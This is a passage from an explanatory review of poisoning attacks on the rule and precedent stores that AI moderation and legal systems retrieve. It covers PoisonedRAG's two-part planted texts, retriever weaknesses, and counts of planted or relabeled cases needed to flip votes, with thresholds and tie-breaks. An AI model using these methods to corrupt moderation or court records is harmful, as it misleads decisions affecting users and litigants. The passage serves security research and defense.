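# Poisoning the rules and precedents that AI decision systems retrieve

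## How a system decides by looking up rules and past cases

A retrieval-grounded normative system is software that retrieves written rules or past cases and uses them to justify a judgment about what is allowed or required. Social media platforms use such systems to moderate posts, lawyers use them for research, and some courts use them to prepare decisions. AI researchers have also proposed them as a way to guide how chatbots answer difficult requests. The policies, statutes or regulations are kept in a searchable collection called a rule store, and past cases and their outcomes are kept in another called a precedent store. Because the judgment depends on what the search returns, anyone who can change these collections has some influence over the judgment. Poisoning means adding or altering stored texts so that the system gives the answer an attacker wants.

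### From a comment to a verdict

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) illustrate their moderation tool with a Reddit comment inviting readers to join a chat group for a Roblox game based on the series Hunter x Hunter. The comment contains no insults or threats. Whether to keep or remove it depends on how the community treats promotion, which written guidelines often leave vague.

The automated version of their system decides what to do with a new comment by finding similar comments that moderators have already judged. It converts the new comment into a list of numbers, compares that list with the lists for the stored comments, and fetches the fifteen closest. For each of the fifteen, a language model reads the old comment, the moderators' decision on it, and the new comment, then marks the old comment as relevant or not. If it marks nine as relevant and moderators had removed seven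 of them, the system decides to remove the new comment. The relevant comments are the justification, and a moderator who doubts the decision can open them and check the comparison.

The list of numbers is called an embedding. An embedding model E takes a text x and returns z = E(x), typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Systems usually compare two texts by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by both lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

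sim(x, c) = (z_x · z_c) / (‖z_x‖ ‖z_c‖)

With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Top-k retrieval then ranks the stored cases by this score and keeps the k highest:

N_k(x) = the k cases c in the store with the largest sim(x, c)

Large collections need an index that finds near neighbors without comparing every pair, at the price of an occasional miss.

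Systems differ in how they use what they retrieve. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the question x together with the retrieved texts N_k(x) and chooses an answer y according to p(y | x, N_k(x)), the probability of each answer given both. Other systems generate nothing and count the outcomes of the cases they found.

None of these formulas has a term for whether a case really happened, who decided it, or whether a later decision overturned it. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that closeness between embeddings has to stand in for relevance, because an online community has no index like the ones that let lawyers narrow a search of a legal database by jurisdiction or statute.

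### How retrieved cases become an outcome

Chen and Zhang call their method case law grounding. It retrieves cases, selects the relevant ones, and adopts the most common outcome among them. If two outcomes tie, it picks the one attached to the nearest case. If the model finds no relevant cases, the method uses the outcome of the nearest retrieved case, so a single stored comment determines the decision.

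They tested the method on five groups. Three were Reddit communities (r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts), and the task was to reproduce the moderators' decisions to keep or remove comments. The other two were groups of raters who scored the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. One group had seen toxic posts online but had never been the target of one, and the other had been both witnesses and targets. With k = 15, a language model using precedents beat the same model using written guidelines by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of the five groups, with the largest gain in r/Games. In r/AmItheAsshole, the difference was 10.6 points and not statistically significant.

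These are large gains, though the test favors precedents somewhat. The correct answer was whatever the group had decided, so a method that copies the group's earlier decisions has an advantage over guidelines that moderators may follow only loosely. The samples were also small. In the version where people did the selecting, the r/Coronavirus result rests on one batch of ten comments.

In the human-led version, participants marked which retrieved cases applied and then gave their own verdict, which they could base on something else. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were no more accurate than verdicts from people who had read the guidelines. The gain appeared only when the marked precedents were binding, meaning that their majority outcome became the decision whatever the participant thought. The pattern was reversed for r/AmItheAsshole, where the free verdicts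 beat the guidelines by 20 points and the binding ones did not. Chen and Zhang did not run the comparison for language models because the full set of precedents would not fit into the model's input.

Law has the same feature. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares judges with AI models and points out that precedent is distinctive because it can make judges follow decisions they disagree with. A judge can still distinguish an old case by showing that its facts differ in a way that matters, and a court with the authority to do so can overrule it. Case law grounding has a counterpart to distinguishing, since the model can mark a case as not relevant, but it has no counterpart to overruling, so a wrong past outcome counts as much as a right one.

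A system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu takes the language model out of the final decision altogether. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe how it works. An extraction model first reduces each post, including its images and any speech, to a structured summary: a handful of suspicious phrases kept word for word, the core claim, the topic, and the type of expression. The system embeds that summary and retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 stored cases. Each case i carries its own similarity threshold τ_i, and it votes for its own label only if

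sim(x, c_i) ≥ τ_i

The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. Cases whose risk is only implicit get higher thresholds, so their votes count for close matches but not for harmless posts that are vaguely similar. When no case clears its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer, which is considerably safer than defaulting to the nearest case's label.

Lu and colleagues measured the system on posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. Averaged over the levels, its precision (the share of posts given a label that deserve it) was 84.6% and its recall (the share of posts deserving a label that receive it) was 83.9%. The best competing system reached 79.5% and 78.6%. The results depend heavily on the make-up of the library. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 83.8 to 64.0 when the library had only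 1,000 cases, to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can overwhelm a vote, which is also what an attacker planting copies would want.

Meta's Class-RAG (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which screens the prompts people type into generative AI tools, leaves more of the judgment to a model. It keeps one library of safe examples and another of unsafe ones, each example with a label and a short explanation. For every incoming prompt, the system fetches the two nearest examples from each library, ranked by straight-line distance between embeddings. (For embeddings of equal length, this gives the same order as cosine similarity.) A language model that Meta fine-tuned for the job reads the four examples together with the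 prompt and returns a probability that the prompt is unsafe. Because the system always fetches two examples from each library, adding more under one label doesn't reduce the number fetched under the other.

Chen and colleagues tested how far such a model follows its examples rather than its own training. They swapped every label in the library, so that safe examples appeared as unsafe and the reverse, and deleted the explanations. The model then classified 99.49% of the safe prompts as unsafe, but only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts as safe. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model, which had memorized a good deal about harmful content before it saw the library. An attacker could hardly relabel a whole library, so the test is an extreme case, but it suggests that a corrupted store can block innocent material more easily than it can let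 harmful material through, at least on subjects where training has already strongly shaped the model's judgments. Training helps much less when the model must decide whether one community tolerates links to chat groups.

### Do past cases improve decisions?

The evidence on whether adding past decisions to written rules improves accuracy is mixed, and the effect depends on the model. In the cleanest comparison, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) gave two models, Jev and Laya, a full list of written rules, then added the five nearest past decisions and changed nothing else. Both models pick from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev's rate of exactly correct decisions rose from 52.7% to 65.1% on comments from six Reddit communities, and from 29.4% to 51.6% on sentences labeled under Facebook's hate speech policy. Laya lost 1.4 points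 on the Reddit comments and improved from 6.2% to a still poor 15.5% on the Facebook sentences. On a set of offensive tweets, the retrieved examples made Laya markedly worse at telling offensive from harmless.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that rules and precedents worked about equally well when tried separately on posts from the social network Bluesky. The best model, Gemini 3.5, scored an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with past decisions as examples. Only 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts were harmful, too few for the difference to be meaningful. The models did best with typical examples of each kind of violation. They flagged too many posts when given the past decisions most similar to the post under review, which is how top-k retrieval chooses examples. Using examples also cost more than using written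 rules, 2.7 times as much for Gemini 3.5, because every query has to include the old posts and their images.

Some developers use cases to train a model, so the model has nothing to look up when it makes a decision. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared a long list of safety rules with a few simple rules plus illustrative cases. They found the second approach better at keeping open models from complying with harmful requests, and then trained models to reason that way.

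### Why designers want an editable store

If accuracy were the only consideration, the case for retrieval would be fairly modest. The larger attraction is that staff can change the system's behavior by changing a collection of texts. Chen and colleagues put the delay for an edit to Class-RAG's library at minutes to hours, against days to weeks for retraining a model. In one test they added 1,691 examples from two datasets unlike the one the model had trained on. On the harder of the two, a standard measure of how well the system separates unsafe from safe prompts, where 1 is perfect, went from 0.229 to 0.791 with no retraining. (The new examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, which no doubt helped.)

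CaseLaw's designers tested a change of policy by adding four exemptions, including ones for people who express regret over a missed relationship and people who discuss one individual without generalizing to all men or all women. The exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of 50,000 posts, though the text of the posts stayed the same. To follow such a change, moderators search the library for the affected cases and relabel them, leaving the embeddings as they are. CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a conventionally fine-tuned model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. A comparison system that started with the same library but kept the old labels fell from 64.6% to 47.6% in precision on medium-risk posts, which suggests that up-to-date labels account for a good part of CaseLaw's advantage.

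The features that make the store convenient for staff also help an attacker, whose edits take effect within minutes and require no access to the model. One planted text (any text an attacker has placed in the store) among 40,000 comes up only for questions that resemble it, so the system's average accuracy may not change and the system would still pass a routine test. The greater weakness is that these designs treat the record as authoritative. Chen and Zhang, borrowing the legal doctrine that courts should stand by earlier decisions, treat the judgment attached to any retrieved case as "a reliable source of truth." That assumption is sensible if honest moderators made the record and nobody has changed it since. Even then, Mazzoni and Failla caution, precedents may reproduce old inconsistency and bias.

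### Who can write to the store

Twenty senior moderators labeled CaseLaw's initial cases in five rounds, with double-blind checks on a tenth of each round. An insider or someone with a stolen staff account can do the most direct damage, but organizations already know how to guard staff access.

Users can influence the collection of past cases that a system relies on. When a platform records an appeal together with its result, the person appealing has written part of a future precedent. Users can also influence a collection without writing any of it. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that retrains on fresh cases, as often as daily, instead of retrieving them. Candidates for the violating cases include videos with more than 30 user reports, videos disliked by more than half of the users who respond to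 them, and widely played videos whose comments are over 80% negative. Human annotators then decide whether each video breaks the rules, so users cannot dictate the outcome, but they can get a video reviewed by reporting it together.

In court, the equivalent writers are litigants, whose lawyers draft filings to persuade. Judges adopt facts, arguments and citations from these filings, and their orders join the decisions that later searches retrieve. Court AI tools such as Brazil's Galileu expose a model to the filings before any judge has weighed them.

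Texts also come from websites, whose writers may not know that the store exists. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for building a collection of precedents to guide AI models, with legal advice as the trial subject. The researchers began with 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. In six workshops, twenty legal experts named the facts that would change how an AI model should respond, such as whether children play the game. GPT-4 then wrote versions of each question that varied those facts. In the proposed final step, paid members of the public rate how appropriate different kinds of answer are, and may also edit the cases. A finished entry can therefore contain the words of an anonymous poster, a language model and a crowd worker, and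 a later system would retrieve it as a single precedent.

Finally, the system itself can write library entries. GPT-4's variations are one example, and the explanations that a larger Llama model wrote for Class-RAG's library are another. CaseLaw also feeds its own decisions back into its library. Its live decisions accumulate in a separate log, so anyone who can post on the platform can put material there. Moderators audit a sample, and a whole batch becomes eligible for the library when they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. The audit keeps errors from compounding freely, but a batch can still pass with one in twenty sampled labels wrong, and nobody may have looked at the cases outside the sample.

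### The routes of attack

Some attacks change the store. An attacker can plant a fabricated precedent, which is either a case that never existed or a real case with an invented holding (the holding is what the court or moderator decided). In a rule store, an attacker can plant a false provision or a forged amendment that appears to change a genuine rule.

Other attacks work through the question or the documents submitted with it. A party can cite an authority that does not exist, or claim that a newer rule has replaced the one in force. It can also slant the description of its own situation so that it closely resembles the precedents it wants the system to retrieve and differs from the rest. Prompt injection places instructions to the model inside material that the model should read but not follow, for instance in text that human readers cannot see.

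False precedents can arise without an attacker. A language model sometimes produces a hallucinated citation, which is a made-up reference, and a lawyer who doesn't check it may include it in a filing. A court may then repeat the citation in an order, and that order can enter the collection that the next system searches.

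## How planted text gets retrieved and believed

A planted text works only if the search returns it for the attacker's target question and the language model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built an attack around these two requirements, and much of the later work on poisoning RAG systems uses it for comparison. They tested it on factual questions, such as who runs OpenAI, and on the models available in 2024. They did not test it on rules or past cases, but systems that use those fetch and read texts in the same way.

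### The two conditions

The attacker chooses M questions x_1, ..., x_M and a wrong answer r_i for each one, then adds N texts per question to the store D. If Γ stands for all the planted texts together, the attacker wants to solve

max over Γ of (1/M) Σ_i 1[ LLM(x_i, N_k(x_i; D ∪ Γ)) = r_i ]

As before, N_k is the set of k texts that the search returns, but the store now includes the planted texts. The term 1[...] equals 1 if the model's answer matches the attacker's and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer.

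The attacker in this scenario can neither read the store nor query the answering model, so solving the problem directly is hopeless. Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions that each planted text p should meet:

Retrieval condition: p ∈ N_k(x; D ∪ Γ)

Generation condition: LLM(x, {p}) = r

The generation condition describes a model that reads only the text p. This is a simplification, since a real system would also show the model other texts. The researchers assumed that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others.

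A planted text must rank high enough to be retrieved and must also persuade the model of the wrong answer, and these two conditions can conflict. An exact copy of the question ranks very high but contains no answer, while a passage written to support the wrong answer may rank too low to be retrieved. PoisonedRAG therefore puts a retrieval part, s, in front of a persuasion part, t. A language model writes t, a passage of about 30 words that presents the wrong answer as true. The attacker tests t by giving it to their own model along with the question, and generates a new passage if the model doesn't give the wrong answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average. Adding s moves the embedding of the whole text closer to that of the question.

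The choice of s depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever, meaning the embedding model and the similarity measure that rank the texts. A black-box attacker has no access to it and simply uses the question as s, since nothing resembles a question more than the question does. A white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when an organization uses a published model. (ChatRTX, a RAG program from NVIDIA, uses one by default.) This attacker starts from the question and replaces words one after another to approach

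s* = the s that maximizes sim(x, s ⊕ t)

The search uses the retriever's gradients to find replacements that are likely to raise the similarity. It takes about 26 seconds per text, while the black-box version takes almost no time.

### What PoisonedRAG measured

The main test used Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions that have short factual answers, planted five texts for each, and had the system fetch five passages per question. The answering model was PaLM 2, which Google has since retired. The system answered 70% of the questions correctly without planted texts, but the black-box attack made it give the attacker's answer to 97%. The same attack reached 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and 91% on MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches. The white-box attack,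 which had access to the retriever's parameters, also reached 97% on Natural Questions but did slightly worse on the other two sets, perhaps because replacing words blurred the meaning of the texts.

Simpler attacks show why both conditions matter. Five bare copies of the question took all five places in the search results, yet the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The persuasive passages without the question in front succeeded 69% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the effect of persuasion alone, because these passages discuss the subject of the question and still took about half of the places. On HotpotQA they took 99% of the places and succeeded every time, so putting the question in front added nothing there. A string of characters optimized to make a model give the attacker's answer fails the retrieval condition more clearly. The search never returned it,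 and the success rate was 2%.

The headline result mostly shows how a model answers when nearly all of its evidence comes from the attacker. The system fetched five passages, and the five planted texts made up 96% of what the model read. When the system fetched 50 passages instead, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high given that at most five of the 50 were planted.

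The search returned a planted text for only 0.3% of the 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, and the planted texts changed none of the answers.

### Newer models

Later measurements are mostly lower. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran the black-box attack with the original code, and it succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions. The planted texts reached the search results as reliably as before, so the drop came from the generation condition. Some of the drop occurred because GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that both wrote the persuasive passages and answered the questions, often failed to write a passage that worked. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, success against the same answering model rose to 84%. Since an attacker can use whichever model writes best, 84% is the better estimate of the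 risk to that system. All ten answering models the researchers compared were vulnerable, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the rest.

*DenialRAG* (2026) covers more recent models and uses one planted text per question. On average, PoisonedRAG's texts succeeded 54.7% of the time against four cheaper models and 42.8% against four frontier models. The study's own attack reached 52.3% against GPT-4o, 69.3% against GPT-5.2 and 39.7% against GPT-5.5, so a newer model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. The averages may be lower for frontier models because they rely more firmly on what they learned in training when a retrieved text contradicts it.

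Results differ between studies partly because the studies score success differently. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's chosen answer appeared in the output, even if the output mentioned it only to reject it. When they read the outputs themselves, the success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%. The gap was much wider in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), which repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted text per question and a small Llama 2 model. The success rate was 64.3% by text matching, but 48.2% when GPT-4 judged whether the output endorsed the answer.

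Most of these tests also leave out steps that are common in working systems. These systems usually cut long documents into chunks before indexing them, and they may use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the list. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks weaken severely after these steps, but it also presents a new attack designed to survive them. Chunking would hurt a text made of two parts because a cut between them separates the claim from the part that ranks well, so the chunk containing the claim ranks lower.

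### Which retrievers are vulnerable

PoisonedRAG, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark and SilentRetrieval all used Contriever by default, a retriever that is unusually easy to attack. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, compared it with seven others, six of which use a large language model to produce the embeddings. They used full access to the retriever to tune 50 short texts to rank high for a set of training questions, then planted the texts among millions of passages. Then they asked new questions and counted how often at least one of the 50 appeared in the top 20 results.

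On Natural Questions, Contriever retrieved a planted text for 94.8% of the questions. Two newer retrievers based on language models did better, with 5.2% for Qwen3 and none for GTE. Not all retrievers of the newer type are as safe, and Linq retrieved a planted text for 43.8% of the questions on HotpotQA. Size seems to help within one family, as Qwen3's figure on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% with the smallest version to 11.0% with the largest. Li and colleagues could not explain GTE's perfect record because its developers have not published how they trained it.

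Contriever ranks texts by dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the lengths of the two embedding vectors. An attacker can therefore raise a text's score by making its vector longer, whatever the text is about. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack called Phantom, which makes a system refuse every question that contains a chosen word, exploits the same weakness. On Natural Questions, Phantom succeeded 97% of the time with dot product and never with cosine similarity. The choice of measure hardly affected the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which doesn't depend on this weakness.

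In Li and colleagues' tests, texts tuned for one retriever affected less than 1% of questions on any other retriever they tried. These texts were meaningless mixtures of word fragments from several languages and presumably exploited quirks of a single model. Qian used readable texts, each aimed at one question. After tuning on Contriever, they reached the top ten results for an average of 64.7% of the questions across five other retrievers, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Cohere. An attacker who doesn't know the retriever therefore does better with an ordinary-looking passage on the right subject than with optimized gibberish.

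Qian's method also shows how much meeting one condition can interfere with meeting the other. It starts from the genuine passage that ranks first for the question. Adding a sentence with the attacker's claim changed the embedding so much that the passage reached the top ten for only 38.2% of the questions. Replacing some of the passage's words to strengthen its match with the question before adding the claim raised this to 84.6%.

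Better retrievers offer less protection against an attacker who copies the question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five copies of each question in two small scientific collections. The pretrained retriever BGE-small returned at least one of them in the top ten for every question. BGE-small is a modest model, and the study did not test the large retrievers that did well against Li and colleagues' attack. But retrievers rank texts by their closeness to the question, so a good one seems unlikely to rank a copy of the question low.

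Some systems combine embeddings with keyword search, so a planted text has to rank well in both. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that this makes attacks significantly harder, but an attacker who tuned texts for both kinds of search at once still succeeded in 20% to 44% of attempts.

### Does a larger store dilute the poison?

One might expect a few planted texts to disappear among millions of genuine ones. They mostly don't. Zou and colleagues repeated their black-box test on a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times the size of the original, and success on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 95%. Qian varied the size of the store more systematically, with one planted text per question:

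| Passages in the store | Planted text in the top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

When the store was 210 times as large, retrieval of the planted texts fell by 12 points and the attack's success fell by 18. Qian suggests that success fell faster because the model had more good evidence to weigh against the planted text. Some planted texts may also have slipped from the top five results, which the model read, into the next five, which it didn't.

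The number of genuine texts that answer the particular question matters far more. Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts for each attacked question to the Natural Questions store. These 500 texts made up less than 0.02% of the total, but they cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%. With 30 per question, the rate fell to 3%. In the original store, the search typically found only one passage supporting the correct answer, which left most of the places in the results open to the attacker. The experiment overstates the benefit, however, because each added text began with the exact wording of the attacked question. The attack uses the same technique, and the defenders could copy it only because they knew which questions to protect.

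Published success rates are hard to interpret without knowing what else was in the store. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions with one planted text per question, but its store held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones.

How well planted text competes with genuine text also depends on how people phrase their requests. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) examined a store of 712,248 protein records, many of which follow the same template. Requests that followed the template too matched genuine records very closely, and 58% of these requests retrieved a planted record aimed at them, compared with 97% of free-text requests. Planted records also did better when the researchers reduced the number of genuine ones.

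A precedent store is likely to be uneven in the same way. A common type of dispute may have dozens of genuine decisions close to any new case, and they would crowd out a planted one, much as the added texts did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A rare or novel dispute may have only one or two, so a planted case would have the least competition on the questions where people most need help from precedent.

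### From factual questions to rules and cases

The retrieval condition applies equally to rules and cases, because the search ranks them by the same formula. Some evidence suggests that the generation condition also carries over to judgments. Zou and colleagues tried their attack on a task in which the model decides whether the retrieved texts support a claim, refute it or don't settle it. The black-box attack produced the verdict the attacker wanted 97% of the time. This task is closer to applying a rule than naming a chief executive is, but each claim still had one correct verdict.

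In the factual tests the attacker knew the exact wording of the question. Questions about rules and cases are harder to predict. A moderation system receives a post, and a legal research tool receives a description of someone's situation, and an outsider can rarely foresee the wording of either. But an attacker may not need the exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the attacked questions, PoisonedRAG's black-box attack still succeeded on 87% of them in Natural Questions and 79% in MS MARCO. Sung and colleagues measured how much of a long question an attacker needs to know. For each of 162 questions with at least eight substantive words, they planted five texts that contained only a few of those words. With two words chosen at random, about a fifth of the total, a planted text reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. The store held only 5,183 documents,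 so the planted texts had little competition, and the study measured only retrieval.

Some systems rewrite the input before searching, which makes the search query harder for an attacker to guess. Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw, for example, searches with a structured summary of the post. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning worked less well in conversations where the system rewrote each question using what the user had said earlier.

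The person who plants a case may also be the one who later asks the question. A user whose appeal becomes a stored precedent can write their next post to match it, and a litigant who gets a false decision into a database can do the same with a later filing. PoisonedRAG assumes that an outside attacker knows the question in advance, but these attackers know it because they write it.

Normative questions may also have several defensible answers, which probably helps the attacker. A false claim about a well-known fact has to overcome what the model learned in training. In about 18% of the failed attacks Qian recorded, the model kept to its own knowledge of a well-established fact, such as the speed of light. A model has no comparable knowledge of one forum's customs or of what a court decided last month.

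Attacks on open questions are also harder to measure. An attack success rate is meaningful only if the attacker's answer is wrong and the system wouldn't have given it anyway. Zhang and colleagues ensured this by dropping every question to which the unpoisoned system already gave the attacker's answer. For a borderline post, the system's decision might change from one run to the next even without an attack. A fair test would run the same posts many times with and without the planted cases, and count only the difference.

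Finally, a precedent has to be applicable as well as relevant. A passage about OpenAI's leadership only needs to be on the right subject, but a past case on the right subject may not apply, because its facts differ in an important way or its court's decisions aren't binding. How much this hinders an attacker depends on the system. In Chen and Zhang's case law grounding, a planted case must pass the model's relevance check. In CaseLaw, it needs only the right label and enough similarity to clear the threshold. A planted case has to meet the most requirements in a system that writes a reasoned judgment, since the model may consider the invented court, date and reasoning as well as the facts.

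In one respect, a false case is easier to construct than a false fact. PoisonedRAG needed two parts in each planted text because a copy of the question contains no answer, but every stored case includes an outcome. A planted case with nearly the same facts as the one the attacker wants to win will rank high in the search, look applicable, and supply the answer through its outcome. PoisonedRAG and the later studies of factual questions did not test this, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Written rules are harder to exploit this way because they use general terms. A planted provision that repeated the details of one dispute would look odd among genuine ones, and a provision in ordinary statutory language would have to compete with them for a place in the search results.

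## How many fabricated precedents it takes to change a decision

The number of fabricated precedents needed to change a decision depends on how the system uses the cases it retrieves. If it treats their outcomes as votes, the number can be calculated. If a language model reads the cases and then decides, the number has to be measured by experiment. If every precedent is binding, one planted case may control a large share of later disputes. No experiment appears to have added false cases to a precedent store and counted how many were needed to change a decision, so the figures for voting and binding precedent are derived rather than measured. The nearest experiment changed the recorded outcomes of genuine cases.

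### Planting cases in a vote

Suppose a system like CaseLaw retrieves sixteen cases, all eligible to vote, with ten votes for removing a post and six for keeping it. An attacker who wants the post kept plants a case that closely resembles it and is labeled "keep." Because the system retrieves only sixteen cases, the planted case pushes out the lowest-ranked one. If that one was a vote to remove, the count goes from 10–6 to 9–7. A second such swap produces an 8–8 tie, and a third reverses the decision at 7–9. If the case pushed out was a vote to keep, the count stays at 10–6.

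The attacker usually can't choose which cases drop out. If the six votes to keep rank lowest, the first six planted cases only replace other votes to keep, and the attacker needs nine in total. Nine are always enough, because nine votes out of sixteen are a majority. If the two labels were scattered at random through the ranking, three planted cases would be enough 21% of the time, four 51% of the time, and six 91% of the time. These figures assume that the planted cases outrank the genuine ones they push out.

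More generally, let s_a be the number of votes for the leading outcome a, and s_b the number for the attacker's outcome b. Suppose q planted cases replace votes for a, and u planted cases take places that held no vote for either outcome. The new margin is

s_a − s_b − 2q − u

A margin of zero is a tie, and a negative margin reverses the decision. The formula omits planted cases that replace votes for b because they don't change the margin.

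Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved the matching guarantee. The outcome of a nearest-neighbor vote cannot change as long as the number of cases an attacker modifies, adds or removes is at most

⌈(s_a − s_b + t) / 2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and t is 1 if a fixed rule awards ties to a and 0 if it awards them to b. A 10–6 vote therefore withstands two changes in the first situation and one in the second. Voting has a real advantage here, since no single case can move the margin by more than two, however persuasive its text.

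The winning margin is often smaller when a decision has more than two possible outcomes. CaseLaw sorts posts into four risk levels, and if the votes split 6–5–3–2, a single planted case can change the decision by replacing a vote for the leader with one for the runner-up. Retrieving more cases makes a decision harder to change. In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, Gao and colleagues (2021) define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of changes to the stored examples that alters it, and in their tests on images of handwritten digits it rose with the number of neighbors. For CaseLaw, Lu and colleagues found that going from 16 cases to 24 changed precision and recall by no more than two percentage points. Overturning a 10–6 vote takes at least three planted cases, while overturning a 15–9 vote takes at least four. This gain is modest and disappears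 when the store doesn't hold 24 cases on the subject.

A planted case can also affect a decision without being retrieved for it, as *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) points out. If designers choose a setting such as k, the number of cases retrieved, by testing it on the stored cases, false cases anywhere in the store can affect that choice and so change the vote on other decisions.

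### Thresholds, ties and rare issues

In CaseLaw, some retrieved cases may miss their thresholds and not vote. Suppose nine of the sixteen retrieved cases miss theirs, and the other seven split 5–2. Planted cases will mostly replace nonvoting cases, so each one adds a vote without removing any. Three planted cases then produce a tie, and four reverse the decision. In this situation, thresholds halve the effect of each planted case, but they also leave fewer genuine votes for the attacker to overcome.

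| Genuine votes | Retrieved cases that don't vote | Planted cases for a tie | Planted cases for a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 10–6 | 0 | 2 to 8 | 3 to 9 |
| 5–2 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 1–0 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| none | 16 | – | 1 decides alone |

The bottom rows describe rare issues, which are the easiest to capture because one false case is enough. As a safeguard, CaseLaw normally refers a post to a human reviewer when no case qualifies. But a planted case that clears the system's threshold would win the vote 1–0, and the reviewer would never see the post.

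The attacker doesn't normally set the planted case's threshold. Before a case enters the library, CaseLaw's operators test candidate thresholds on a separate set of posts and pick one that catches violations without flagging too many safe posts. A harmful post labeled "safe" would presumably get a high threshold, since a low one would let other violations through. The case would then apply only to close matches, but the attacker can still exploit it by writing a later post that closely matches it. An insider who can edit thresholds has the easier option of raising those of the genuine cases so that they no longer apply, without changing any label or text.

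Tie-breaking rules can reduce the number of cases an attacker needs to plant by one. Chen and Zhang's case law grounding breaks a tie in favor of the nearest case's outcome, and the nearest case is likely to be a planted one if the attacker has copied the details of the target. Two planted cases would then be enough to overturn a 10–6 vote by turning it into an 8–8 tie. CaseLaw compares the average similarity of the cases on each side, which also favors near-copies, though the six genuine cases on the attacker's side would lower its average. Lu and colleagues saw no ties between the leading labels in their tests, but those tests didn't include an attacker trying to cause one. An attacker couldn't influence a tie-break that follows a fixed order of labels, as in Jia and colleagues' proof.

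### Changing labels and deleting cases

An attacker who can edit existing records doesn't need to get new cases retrieved, because the search already returns the genuine ones. Changing one of the ten "remove" votes to "keep" shifts the margin by two, wherever that case ranks. Three relabeled cases therefore always reverse a 10–6 vote, while it might take nine planted cases to do the same.

A relabeled case also counts as a vote in every other search that returns it. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) studies which labels to flip, given a fixed number of flips, to change the most decisions. When there are only two possible labels, its algorithm provably comes close to the best choice. To use the algorithm, an attacker would need a copy of the store, which an insider might have but an ordinary user would not.

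Deletion is less reliable because the case that ranked seventeenth moves up to fill the gap. If that case is a vote to keep, deleting a vote to remove shifts the margin by two. If it is another vote to remove, the margin doesn't change. If it falls below the retrieval threshold, nothing fills the gap and the margin shifts by one. Reversing a 10–6 vote then takes five deletions. Deletion also can't produce an outcome that no remaining case supports, so deleting the only precedent on a rare issue sends the post to a human reviewer. But deletion leaves no false text for an auditor to find.

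### When a language model weighs the cases

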